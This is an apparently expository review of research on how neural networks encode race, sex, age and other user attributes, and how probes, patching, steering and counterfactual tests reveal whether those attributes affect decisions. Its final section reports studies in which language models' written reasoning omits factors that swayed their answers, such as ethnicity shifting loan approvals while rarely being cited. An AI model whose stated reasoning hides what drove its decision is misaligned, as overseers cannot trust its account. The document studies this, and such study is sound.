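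On the face data, adversarial training and the information penalty each reduced the probe's accuracy on race from 62.2% to 53.3%, still well above 42.5%. Gender accuracy fell from 90.4% to 90.2% with adversarial training and to 88.2% with the information penalty. The drops were larger on other tasks. Adversarial training made the tweet model 18 points worse at predicting age, and the probe could still identify the author 34% of the time. The information penalty cut accuracy at recognising people from 77% to 30%.

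Censoring seemed more successful than it was, partly because the probes were weak. Song and Shmatikov trained a separate network explicitly to predict the attribute, then learned a transformation that made censored activations resemble that network's activations. After adversarial training, a probe on the transformed activations identified race 59.4% of the time, recovering most of the lost accuracy. The transformation receives only the censored activations, so any information it recovers was still in them.

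Stronger censoring did not reliably help. For race, a stronger adversary made the probe more accurate. Censoring a network's early layers at the highest strength lowered performance on the original task by 20 to 45 points. Both methods also need training examples that differ in the attribute, so neither could have removed race from the single-race classifiers.

Song and Shmatikov overstate their results when they conclude that censoring cannot suppress this information. The information penalty reduced the probe's accuracy on type of scene from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to the 1.4% baseline, and the transformation raised it only to 3.1%. Accuracy at telling indoors from outdoors fell by only 1.6 points.

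### Race in medical images

Radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to do so and reported AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and predicting it from diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks could still predict race from one ninth of an image, and from images filtered until no anatomy was visible. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify what the networks were relying on.

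These networks were trained to predict race, so the results show that X-rays contain the information, not that a diagnostic model extracts it. The study's preprint, *Reading Race* (2021), tests whether one does. The researchers trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its last hidden layer. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. A network trained directly on race scored 0.97 or 0.98 on the same data set. The disease detector thus kept much of the information about race in a form the new layer could use, but by no means all of it.

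In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also found that models for several chest conditions, for eye disease and for skin disease all encoded age, race and sex. Researchers have since turned to pathology, for instance in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026).

Heart ultrasound is a partial exception. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, but they predicted race less well and did worse at other hospitals. The researchers concluded that the networks were picking up known differences between the patient groups rather than race itself.

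Recent work focuses on foundation models, large networks trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, on which a hospital can train a small classifier. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested several models that had learned from images paired with text, and simple classifiers could predict sex and age from every model's embeddings. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a linear probe recovered demographic information from a model's activations better than three experienced radiologists could from the X-rays.

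*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) compared three foundation models on X-rays from 15,000 patients. The table gives the AUC of linear probes, averaged over the groups within each attribute.

| Model | Trained on | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images with text | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
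| RAD-DINO | Radiology images | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

DINOv2 is not a medical model, but its embeddings reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly and their race better than BiomedCLIP's do.

Askari and Golnari also edited the embeddings to remove the information about age, race and sex that a linear classifier can use. For RAD-DINO, a linear probe's AUC for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a probe with a hidden layer still scored 0.994. An auditor using only the linear probe would have concluded that most of the information about sex was gone.

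Finding that a network encodes a patient's race or sex does not show that its diagnosis depends on either. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) say it is an open problem how to establish that a network uses such information.

### Language models and their users

Nothing in a disease detector's objective mentions race, and the reward for inferring it may be tiny. A language model's objective gives it a much better reason to infer things about people. Such a model first learns by predicting the next word of existing texts, a stage called pretraining, and who wrote a text affects what comes next. With *a* standing for an attribute of the writer, the averaging formula becomes

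P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, *a*) · P(*a* | text)

French makes the reward easy to calculate. A man writes "je suis content" for "I am happy" and a woman writes "je suis contente". Suppose a model has to choose between the two forms. If it has no idea of the writer's gender, it gives each a probability of one half, and its average cross-entropy loss on that word is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the earlier sentences make it 90% likely that the writer is a woman, the best achievable average loss is

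−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33

Estimating gender has halved the loss. Most English words depend far less on the writer's gender, but small gains add up over a very large body of text. The same reasoning applies to a writer's age, religion, nationality or education. Sometimes the next word states the attribute, as in "I am a 34-year-old ...", and gender is then part of what the model has to predict as well as a means of predicting other words.

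Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined what three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B) encode about their users in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They studied 13 attributes, including gender, income, education and political orientation, using about 58,000 texts, roughly half of them real conversations and half adversarial prompts. For each text, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and recorded the probability of each answer, which they call the model's beliefs.

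Their method compresses the beliefs into a short code. One copy of the model processes the conversation, and a trained projection reduces its activations at the last word to 128 numbers. A second copy receives only the question about the user, and another projection adds the 128 numbers to its activations. Training adjusts both projections until the second copy's answers match those the model gives when it has the conversation.

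Averaged over the 13 attributes, linear probes predicted the models' answers with 79% to 80% accuracy from the original activations and 75% to 77% from the 128 numbers. Holmov and colleagues compare this with probes on random vectors, which were 38% to 41% accurate. That baseline is too easy to beat, because the training gave rare and common answers equal weight. Llama's answer on education was "university" for 94% of the texts, so a probe that always predicted "university" would have been 94% accurate. The AUC does not have this problem. It was 0.91 to 0.92 for the original activations, compared with 0.50 for chance.

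These figures measure how well a probe predicts the model's answer about a user, and that answer may be wrong. The activations come from before the model receives any question, so they already contain the information the answer is based on, but they may not yet contain an estimate of, say, the user's income.

Holmov and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of training probes on prompts that state the attribute outright, such as "I don't have much money". These probes worked almost perfectly on similar prompts. On natural conversations, their F1 score, an accuracy measure that here weights every answer category equally, fell to between 0.39 and 0.43, where chance is about 0.34. A probe that detects statements about income may therefore fail to detect when a model infers it.

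Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for individual neurons that contribute to inferences about a user's gender. In their prompts, a user mentions a habit such as lifting heavy weights and asks Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a Wikipedia-style biography box about themselves. The researchers wrote the answer up to the gender field and had the model fill it in. They measured how much each neuron contributed to the word the model chose. One neuron's contribution separated the prompts for men from all the others perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. The best neuron for women reached 0.90, and several for non-binary users reached 0.99 or more.

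These are the best scores from a search over many neurons, and Arora and colleagues call their own prompts contrived. Some of the neurons may simply help produce the word "male" once the model has to name a gender. The experiment shows that Llama can work out a gender from a hobby, but not that it does so when someone asks for a training plan.

A simpler approach is to ask the model. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) asked 18 language models to infer a writer's gender, race, economic status, location and education from each of 212 questions. The questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, contained no demographic cues. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Qwen2.5-72B rarely guessed race or gender but guessed education for more than 95% of the questions.

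The models that answered mostly described the writer as male, White, urban, well-off and highly educated. A model can answer "White" to almost every question by default, without inferring anything about the particular writer. GPT-5's refusals are not evidence that its activations lack the information.

### Three explanations

A network may encode an attribute because the attribute helps with its current task, which is the instrumental case. It may have learned to encode the attribute in pretraining, when the objective was different. Or the encoding may be a by-product of general-purpose features, such as edges and textures in images, that happen to reveal the attribute.

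The evidence is strongest for attributes encoded as by-products of training. Encoding race could not have helped Song and Shmatikov's single-race classifiers with their task, and these were small networks trained from scratch, so the encoding did not come from pretraining either. DINOv2 learned general visual features, yet its embeddings of X-rays reveal a great deal about the patients.

Pretraining seems to increase how much information networks encode about sensitive attributes. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found that a chest X-ray foundation model's features separated the sexes and racial groups more clearly than those of a network trained on one hospital data set. RAD-DINO, whose pretraining included radiology images, likewise encoded more of this information than DINOv2. But neither comparison shows that pretraining rewarded encoding these attributes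 in particular, because a richer model may retain more information of every kind.

Evidence that the current task causes the encoding is harder to find. If networks encoded race because it was useful, a network trained to recognise individual patients should encode it more strongly than one trained to detect disease, since race helps to tell people apart. *Reading Race* includes both networks. The AUC for predicting race from the patient-recognition network was higher for Asian patients (0.90 against 0.80 from the disease-detection network) and White patients (0.87 against 0.84), but slightly lower for Black patients (0.83 against 0.86).

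A cleaner test would change how useful the attribute is and keep nearly everything else fixed. The bank could train two networks from the same starting point on the same applicants, giving one only purchases and the other purchases and employment. In the bank's causal graph, estimating sex helps only the network without employment data. If probes find sex equally well in both networks, its usefulness for predicting default is probably not why they encode it. If probes find sex much more easily in the network without employment data, usefulness is the likely cause. That result would be especially convincing because employment is itself evidence of sex, so the network given more information about sex would have encoded less of it.

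Researchers can isolate the effect of pretraining by running the same probe on a network before any training, after pretraining, and after training on the final task. If an attribute is as readable after pretraining as it is at the end, the network did not need the final task to encode it. Holmov and colleagues probed only chat models, which had already had further training, so their results don't show how much of the information about users dates from pretraining. Probing the pretrained versions of those models would help answer this.

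The explanations can also all be true of the same network. Pretraining may leave general features that happen to reveal sex, and the network may then learn to rely on them when a bank adapts it to predict loan defaults. We therefore can't tell whether a network uses an attribute just from knowing how it came to encode it.

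## How can we tell whether an encoded attribute affects the decision?

A network can encode an attribute without using it, so a successful probe does not show that the attribute affects the decision. Suppose the last hidden layer of the bank's network has only two activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂, the default score is *h*₁ + *h*₂, and *h*₁ − *h*₂ is positive for women and negative for men. A linear probe that computes *h*₁ − *h*₂ then identifies sex perfectly. But if an analyst moves a woman's activations into the male range by subtracting some amount from *h*₁ and adding the same amount to *h*₂, the score does not change.

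Glocker and colleagues raised this problem in response to Gichoya and colleagues, who had frozen a disease detector and trained a new final layer to predict race. Glocker and colleagues ran the same test on a network trained only on ordinary photographs, which could not have learned to extract race from X-rays because it had never processed one. The new layer still predicted race with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for a disease detector. Even a network with random internal numbers gave AUCs of 0.67 to 0.75.

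For a stronger test, an analyst can change the input, or the network's activations while it is running, and check whether the output changes. Changing the activations is called an activation intervention.

### Changing the input

The simplest test is to change one cue and leave the rest of the input alone. For example, researchers might put a man's name on a woman's CV and compare the model's two hiring recommendations. A difference shows that the name affects the output, and the test works even when researchers can't see the model's activations. But it doesn't show that the model used an estimate of sex, because a name can also suggest age, class or nationality.

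The test can also miss an effect. Changing one purchase out of hundreds may barely change the bank network's estimate of sex, and an X-ray has no single cue to edit. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) compared diagnostic models that used ordinary X-rays with models that used images masked or cropped to the lungs. On X-rays from a different hospital, masking reduced the AUC for predicting race from the models' activations from 0.623 to 0.566. The average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups barely changed, from 0.078 to 0.079. But masking also lowered the diagnostic AUC from 0.742 to 0.696, so it removed more than information about race.

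Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, combined an input edit with a probe. They told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct who the user was, then asked it to choose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The 18 identities covered education, religion, race, career, age and gender. Accuracy differed between identities by up to 3.8% and was generally lower than when the prompt gave no identity.

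Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish true answers from false ones using the activations of the model's attention heads, which move information between words. With the ten best heads, accuracy was 86% to 87% for every identity. They conclude that identity cues distort how the model turns its factual knowledge into an answer but leave that knowledge intact.

The input edit is evidence that identity cues change some answers, although the gap between the best and worst of 18 groups would rarely be zero even if the changes were random. The probes are weaker evidence about where the change happens, because they detect truth rather than identity and the researchers did not intervene on any activations. The model's answer may depend on heads outside the top ten, whose contents could change with the user's identity.

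### Patching activations from another run

To find out where an attribute takes effect, researchers can use patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They run the model on a source prompt, save the activations at one place, and put them into the same layer during a run on a different prompt. If the output moves towards what the source prompt implies, the copied activations carry something that can affect the output.

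In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used patching on OLMo-7B-Instruct, a language model whose internals are public. When they asked it to describe a typical patient with sarcoidosis, it described a woman 98% of the time, though women make up about 64% of real US patients. For multiple sclerosis, the figures were 94% and 76%.

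Their source prompt was "The patient is Male". They saved the activations for the word "Male" and patched them in at the name of the disease, trying each layer in turn. To measure the effect they used a rewrite score,

(*p*\* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of the word "Male" before the patch and *p*\* is the probability after it. A rise from 0.02 to 0.51, for instance, scores 0.5. Averaged over six diseases, the score was highest at layer 18, in the middle of the network, and at the last piece of the disease's name. The researchers concluded that the model holds the patient's gender mainly there.

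At their normal size, the patched activations did not reliably change the patients' gender in the descriptions. When the researchers doubled the activations, every patient became a man. The rest of each description stayed much the same. For example, a woman with multiple sclerosis, high blood pressure and diabetes became a man with the same three conditions.

The doubling is a concern because the network may never produce such large activations on its own, so the intervention can reveal behavior that never occurs in normal use. Ahsan and colleagues checked for damage by measuring the text's perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. Perplexity barely changed, so the text was still fluent. That rules out gross damage, but the network could still be reaching its answer by an unusual route.

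Another of their experiments is more convincing. Preeclampsia is a complication of pregnancy, so its name implies a female patient without stating it. They patched activations from that name into prompts about colon cancer, for which the model usually described men. Without scaling, this raised the share of patients described as women from 8% to 96%. Activations from "prostate", scaled up fivefold, also worked outside medicine, changing "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers.

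Patching any single layer changed the patient's race less reliably than patching layer 18 changed gender. Patching had an effect on race at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better. If a network holds several copies of an attribute, replacing one leaves the others in place, so an analyst who patches only one layer may wrongly conclude that the attribute has no effect.

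Ahsan and colleagues then tested whether patching could change a clinical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient", and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. With the female patch, the model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often than with the male patch. A patch for Black patients raised the rate by 8.25 points compared with a patch for White patients. Both effects varied considerably with the wording of the question. When the prompt stated the attribute instead, the differences were 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race.

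In a second task, the model listed possible diagnoses for a medical case. Patching gender changed the average rank of the correct diagnosis by 0.24 places, and patching race changed it by 0.08. Both changes were statistically significant, but each came from a single case.

The results are good evidence that OLMo's clinical answers can depend on its internal representation of gender. They are weaker evidence that the model acts on a gender it has inferred, because the researchers supplied the gender themselves. Some of their prompts also told the model to state the patient's gender or race before assessing the risk, so part of the effect may have come from what the model had just written. To test whether the model acts on its own inference, they could have left the gender-neutral summaries unpatched, found any estimate of gender the model formed from the remaining clues, and overwritten that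 estimate.

### Steering along a direction

Patching copies whole activations, including any information they contain besides the attribute. Steering is meant to be more selective. Researchers find a direction in activation space that corresponds to one concept and shift the activations along it.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) used steering to study whether an attribute such as gender affects a model's internal estimate of a person's competence, and whether that estimate then affects the model's answer. They tested the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

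They wrote one set of sentences that an expert might use, about having studied a topic for years, and another for a beginner. The expertise direction **e** is the average activation for the expert sentences minus the average for the beginner sentences. The expertise score for any prompt is how far its activation **h** lies along that direction:

*E* = **h** · **e** / ‖**e**‖

To steer a model, they replaced **h** with **h** + *α***e**, where *α* sets the strength and a negative *α* pushes towards "beginner".

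The researchers first checked that the direction represents the user's expertise. They had GPT-5 write 100 work questions for each of 20 occupations, then added a line about who was asking. For nearly every occupation, the expertise score was higher when the user worked in the relevant field. Steering towards "expert" made the answers harder to read, as measured by sentence length and vocabulary, and steering towards "beginner" made them simpler.

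They then gave the models 111 CVs for an IT job, each in four versions with names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. The table shows the percentage of candidates that each model recommended hiring.

| Model | Steered towards beginner | Not steered | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

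The direction clearly can affect hiring decisions, although pushing Gemma-2-9B towards "expert" changed nothing. However, the pushes were probably much larger than ordinary differences between candidates. Since **e** is the distance between the average expert sentence and the average beginner sentence, *α* = 1 would move an activation from one average to the other. Fuentes and Mueller used strengths of 5 and −5, and −10 for pushing Gemma-2-9B towards "beginner", which they chose after comparing the effect on reading level with the effect on fluency.

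Steering Llama-3-8B towards "expert" raised its hiring rate, but without steering, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted. The expertise direction can therefore influence Llama's decisions without explaining the ones it normally makes.

The direction may also represent more than expertise. Fuentes and Mueller used the same method to build directions for other qualities, and most of these, including adaptability and collaboration, pointed roughly the same way as expertise. Steering Llama towards either adaptability or collaboration made it recommend every candidate. A direction built from confident and hesitant sentences might partly represent confidence, or a general favourable impression. Researchers can steer along random directions of the same length to check how much of an effect comes from simply disturbing the network.

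So the second step, from the competence estimate to the answer, has reasonable support. The first step, from the attribute to the competence estimate, is less certain. Fuentes and Mueller added lines such as "I'm a woman" to the work questions and measured the expertise score. In their abstract, they state that gender, race and socioeconomic status influence the score. In the main text, they report that Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. But in the caption for the figure showing these scores, they report no significant differences by gender or race.

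The hiring experiment has the same problem. According to the main text, the internal signals differ between demographic groups even though hiring rates do not, but the appendix reports no significant difference by race or gender in either the signals or the hiring rates. For Gemma-2-2B, hiring rates ranged only from 46.8% for Black women to 50.5% for Black men.

These null results don't rule out a small effect. For Gemma-2-2B, each hiring rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The model's average expertise score was about 0.14 higher for men's names than for women's, which is more than half the 0.23 gap between accepted and rejected candidates. Because the same CVs appear under every name, comparing each CV across names would detect smaller differences than comparing group averages does.

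The evidence is stronger for socioeconomic status, which affected both the expertise scores and the answers. Users who described themselves as high-income received more complex answers in most occupations. Fuentes and Mueller count this as bias because they regard income as irrelevant to competence once profession and education are known. But some of their prompts mention only the user's income. High earners are more likely to have degrees, so in those prompts income is evidence of education, and an accurate estimate of expertise could depend on it.

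If the models were using income in this way, stating the user's occupation should shrink the differences. It usually did for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, across demographic groups in general. For Gemma-2-9B, it often made the differences in expertise scores larger, which is hard to explain as sensible use of evidence.

### Removing a direction

Instead of pushing activations along a direction, an analyst can delete it. If **u** is a direction of length 1 that separates women from men, the edit is

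**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **u**)**u**

which leaves everyone at zero along **u**. If the rest of the network stays as it was and the score changes, the network was relying on something along that direction. If the score doesn't change, the network may still be using sex, because it may encode sex along other directions too, or in a form that no single direction captures.

Many studies train a new final classifier after removing the attribute, which can hide the original network's reliance on it. Suppose the bank's network relied on sex, but its activations also contained each applicant's employment. A new classifier could use employment instead and predict just as well, so removing sex would appear to have no effect.

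In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on about 230,000 X-rays from a Boston hospital. They examined 24 patient attributes, including sex, race, age and 20 illnesses, in six foundation models. For each attribute, they calculated how much the embeddings tended to shift with it, subtracted that shift, and trained a new classifier for each of ten findings, such as fluid in the lungs.

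A linear probe could read sex from the original embeddings with an AUC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered the average AUC for the findings by less than 0.001. The probe could also easily read whether a patient was Black or White (0.83), and removing that information lowered the average by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read (0.774), but removing it lowered the average by 0.018, more than removing any other attribute did.

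A small neural network could still recover sex from the edited embeddings with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, so Kim and colleagues say their results measure only linear use. They also tried nonlinear removal on five of the attributes, with random directions as a control. Heart failure and age again mattered most, and sex and race least.

### Unequal errors as evidence of use

Much of the research on medical images starts with a network's errors. If the network uses race, its errors may differ between racial groups, so researchers measure those differences and try to trace their cause.

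Glocker and colleagues did this in 2023 with networks trained on two large sets of chest X-rays. They set the cut-off for declaring an X-ray clear so that the network would wrongly clear 20% of abnormal images. In the Boston data, it wrongly cleared 25% of abnormal images from Black patients. The researchers then resampled the test images so that the racial groups had the same age profile and the same rates of disease, and the figure fell to 21%. Most of the gap had therefore come from differences between the groups in the test data.

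In the other data set, from California, the network detected fluid around the lungs in 71% of affected images from Black patients and 77% of those from White patients. After resampling, the gap remained, at 72% and 78%. To see whether race might be responsible, Glocker and colleagues examined the main ways the network's activations varied between patients. Patterns related to disease did not visibly correlate with race, although statistical tests found some association between race and the network's outputs. They reported no strong evidence that the network used race, but warned that their method could miss weak links.

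Unequal error rates are common even when a model ranks patients equally well in every group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers at two hospitals. None showed a significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. But with the same cut-off for all patients, the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers at one hospital, typically by 12 percentage points, and in 54 at the other, typically by 6.

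This happens when one group's scores are higher overall, for example because that group may be older or have other illnesses that resemble the finding. But a classifier that inferred race and added a fixed amount to the score of everyone in one group would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the pattern whether a model uses race. Lotfinia and colleagues found it even with an untrained image network, so the network's training need not be the cause. Their classifiers could still have learned to use race, since even random networks preserve some information about it.

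Other researchers have compared many networks to see whether those that encode an attribute more strongly also treat groups less equally. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang and colleagues trained thousands of networks with different methods and settings. They report figures for five combinations of diagnosis and attribute, in which stronger encoding correlated with larger gaps in error rates between groups (correlations of 0.59 to 0.82). Networks that encoded less demographic information were also often fairer at hospitals that had not supplied their training data.

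The researchers treat this as evidence that the networks use demographic shortcuts, correlations that hold in the training data but have no clinical basis. The evidence is suggestive, but the settings that strengthened the encoding could also have widened the gaps in some other way. Askari and Golnari's study of privacy illustrates the difficulty. They found that the foundation models that encoded demographics more strongly also leaked more private information, but within any one model, patients whose demographics were more strongly encoded were generally no more vulnerable.

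Kim and colleagues similarly found that a large gap between racial groups can persist after an analyst removes the linear signal for race. Their models' AUCs differed between groups by 0.069 on average, and removing that signal left the gap almost unchanged. Removing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, two illnesses correlated with race, slightly widened it.

A more direct method is to vary the encoding. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained each network to make a diagnosis and, through a second output, to predict a sensitive attribute. They made the network encode the attribute more or less by changing how strongly, and in which direction, the second output influenced training. They trained 125 versions for each diagnosis and checked whether the fairness of the errors changed with the encoding.

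Encoding race affected the networks' diagnoses of an enlarged heart. The more strongly a network encoded race, the more its error rates differed between Black and White patients, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Some versions were fairer than the original and just as accurate. The networks that diagnosed acne, which is far more common in young people, encoded age strongly and made very unequal errors across ages. But varying how strongly they encoded age had no significant effect on fairness, so the unequal errors had another cause.

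This is stronger evidence than a correlation between networks that happen to differ, but training a network to hide age may also make it discard signs of disease that are more common in older patients. A change in its errors could then come from the loss of those signs.

### Does the attribute help the objective?

An attribute that affects a decision is an instrumental intermediate only if the model infers it for itself and the inference helps with the objective. Most of these studies leave at least one of those two conditions untested.

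The language-model experiments mainly test whether a model uses a sensitive attribute. Fuentes and Mueller stated the user's attributes or signalled them with a name, and their hiring task had no correct answers, so it could not show whether using the attributes helped. Ahsan and colleagues inserted the attributes themselves. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so taking gender into account might make the model's predictions more accurate, but the researchers measured only how its answers changed. In the TruthfulQA experiment, the identity cues tended to reduce accuracy. Adapting to the writer may have helped the model predict text during pretraining, and the model may still adapt on questions where doing so makes its answers less accurate.

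Brown and colleagues came closest to testing all the conditions together, because they changed how useful the attribute was. In their original data, patients with fluid around the lungs were on average about three years older than patients without it. The researchers widened the difference to 11 years by dropping some older patients without fluid and some younger patients with it, which made age a much better clue to the diagnosis.

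Networks trained on the altered data encoded age more strongly. A new output layer predicted a patient's age with an average error of 9.2 years, down from 11.8. The AUC for detecting fluid rose from 0.882 to 0.901, but the errors became much less equal across ages. When the researchers trained networks to encode age less, the inequality fell by about half, with only a slight loss of accuracy. In a third version of the data, in which age was no longer a clue, varying how strongly the networks encoded age had no significant effect on fairness.

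When age became more useful, the networks encoded it more and their errors came to depend on it, as we would expect if they were using age instrumentally. However, fluid around the lungs also became a better clue to age in the altered data, so part of the improvement in predicting age may have come from that, without the networks having learned anything more about age.

The experiment also shows that a probe alone can establish little about whether an encoded attribute affects the decision. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the altered data.

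Kim and colleagues provide a second, less direct test. For each attribute and finding, they calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of the finding in patients with and without the attribute. New classifiers trained after the attribute was removed lost more performance when its association with the finding was stronger. The strength of that association accounted for about half of the variation in the losses, and adding how easily a probe could read the attribute explained almost nothing more. Because the classifiers were retrained, the losses measure how much the attribute helps, not whether the original classifiers used it.

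Race was an exception to the pattern. On average, it was as strongly associated with the findings as age was, but removing it reduced performance only about an eighth as much as removing age did. Kim and colleagues attribute much of race's association to illnesses that are more common in some groups. An X-ray can show signs of those illnesses directly, so race may add little once a classifier uses those signs, just as sex added nothing to the bank's predictions once they included employment.

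The bank could test all the conditions at once with the two networks from the previous section's probing experiment, one trained with employment data and one without. In each network, it would find the direction that separates women from men and swap women's and men's positions along it, without retraining. If sex is an instrumental intermediate, the swap should change the scores and make the predictions less accurate in the network trained without employment data, and have much less effect in the other. If the swap changed the scores in both networks but made neither less accurate, both would be using sex without any improvement in their predictions.

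## Does a model's written reasoning reveal the attribute's role?

The bank could run those tests only on a network whose activations it can edit, and companies that rent a language model usually can't edit them. But many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model assessing a loan application might write several paragraphs about the applicant's income and debts before it answers "approve". Reading this text would be a far easier way to learn what role an attribute played, if the text could be trusted.

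Sometimes a model infers a sensitive attribute and cites it as a reason for its decision. When assessing a loan application, for example, it might write that the applicant's purchases suggest she is a woman, that women default less often, and that the loan is therefore safer. Researchers call such a factor verbalised. But the attribute can also change the decision even when the model writes only about income and debts.

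A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and each depends on everything before it. Its written reasoning can therefore help with the answer, much as notes on paper help with long division. But the reasoning can still omit an attribute that influenced the answer, because the application remains part of the input at every step and the model's activations carry far more information than the next word does. An estimate of the applicant's sex, for example, could make the model a little more likely to call a debt "worrying" rather than "manageable", without the word "sex" ever appearing.

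In an early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts with hints that pointed to a particular answer. The models often followed the hints but rarely mentioned them in their reasoning.

### Searching for uncited factors

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for such factors in more realistic decisions. They define an unverbalised bias as a factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions without the model citing it as a justification. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

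To start the search, a language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might sway a decision, such as gender or tone. Another model then writes two versions of each application that differ only in one of those factors. For gender, it might change "Neil" to "Neila" and leave the rest of the CV unchanged. The model under test decides on both versions.

Most pairs get the same decision twice. The evidence comes from the pairs in which the decision flips. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the first version, and *c* the number in which it accepts only the second. If the factor has no effect, flips should be equally common in both directions. McNemar's test measures the imbalance with

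(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and the larger this is, the harder it is to put the imbalance down to chance. Because the search tests dozens of factors on each model, the researchers required much stronger evidence for each one than the usual 5% significance level.

To count as unverbalised, a factor must also be cited in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. Another language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it uses the factor as a justification. Repeating a detail from the application doesn't count. Its verdicts matched those of two human annotators, who also co-wrote the study, in 84 of 100 samples. It more often reported a justification that wasn't there than missed a real one, so the search probably discards some factors that really were unverbalised. The exact threshold matters little, because models cited most factors much more or much less than 30% of the time.

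One of the clearest findings concerns Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. In one pair of applications, a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564 applied for a loan to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income a "strong income level" and approved the loan.

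Over 1,490 such pairs, Claude approved the minority version 6.0 percentage points more often, but it cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the pairs where its decision flipped. The reported p-value implies that about 150 pairs flipped, roughly 120 in favour of the minority applicant and 30 against. McNemar's formula then gives a test statistic of 90² / 150 = 54, and a value above 4 is significant in a single test.

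### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models screened job candidates using CVs from an earlier hiring study, and decided on synthetic loan and university applications. The table shows the number of models with an unverbalised bias and the range of the shifts in percentage points.

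| Task | Applications | Favoured women | Favoured ethnic or religious minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 models (2.8–5.1) | 5 models (2.7–5.1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 models (1.5–2.8) | 2 models (2.0–6.0) |
| Admissions | 1,500 | 3 models (2.6–6.0) | 4 models (2.6–5.8) |

In hiring, the minority candidates were those with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. None of the unverbalised biases favoured men or majority groups. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for bias towards those groups, but they did not test this. They also found unverbalised preferences for fluent English and a formal tone in loan applications, and QwQ-32B preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish.

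For a third of the 52 findings, the reported confidence interval includes zero, which seems to conflict with the claim that all 52 are significant. The researchers probably calculated the intervals with a method for two independent groups, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide. For the ethnicity finding, the reported interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points, while one that used the pairing would run from about 4.4 to 7.6.

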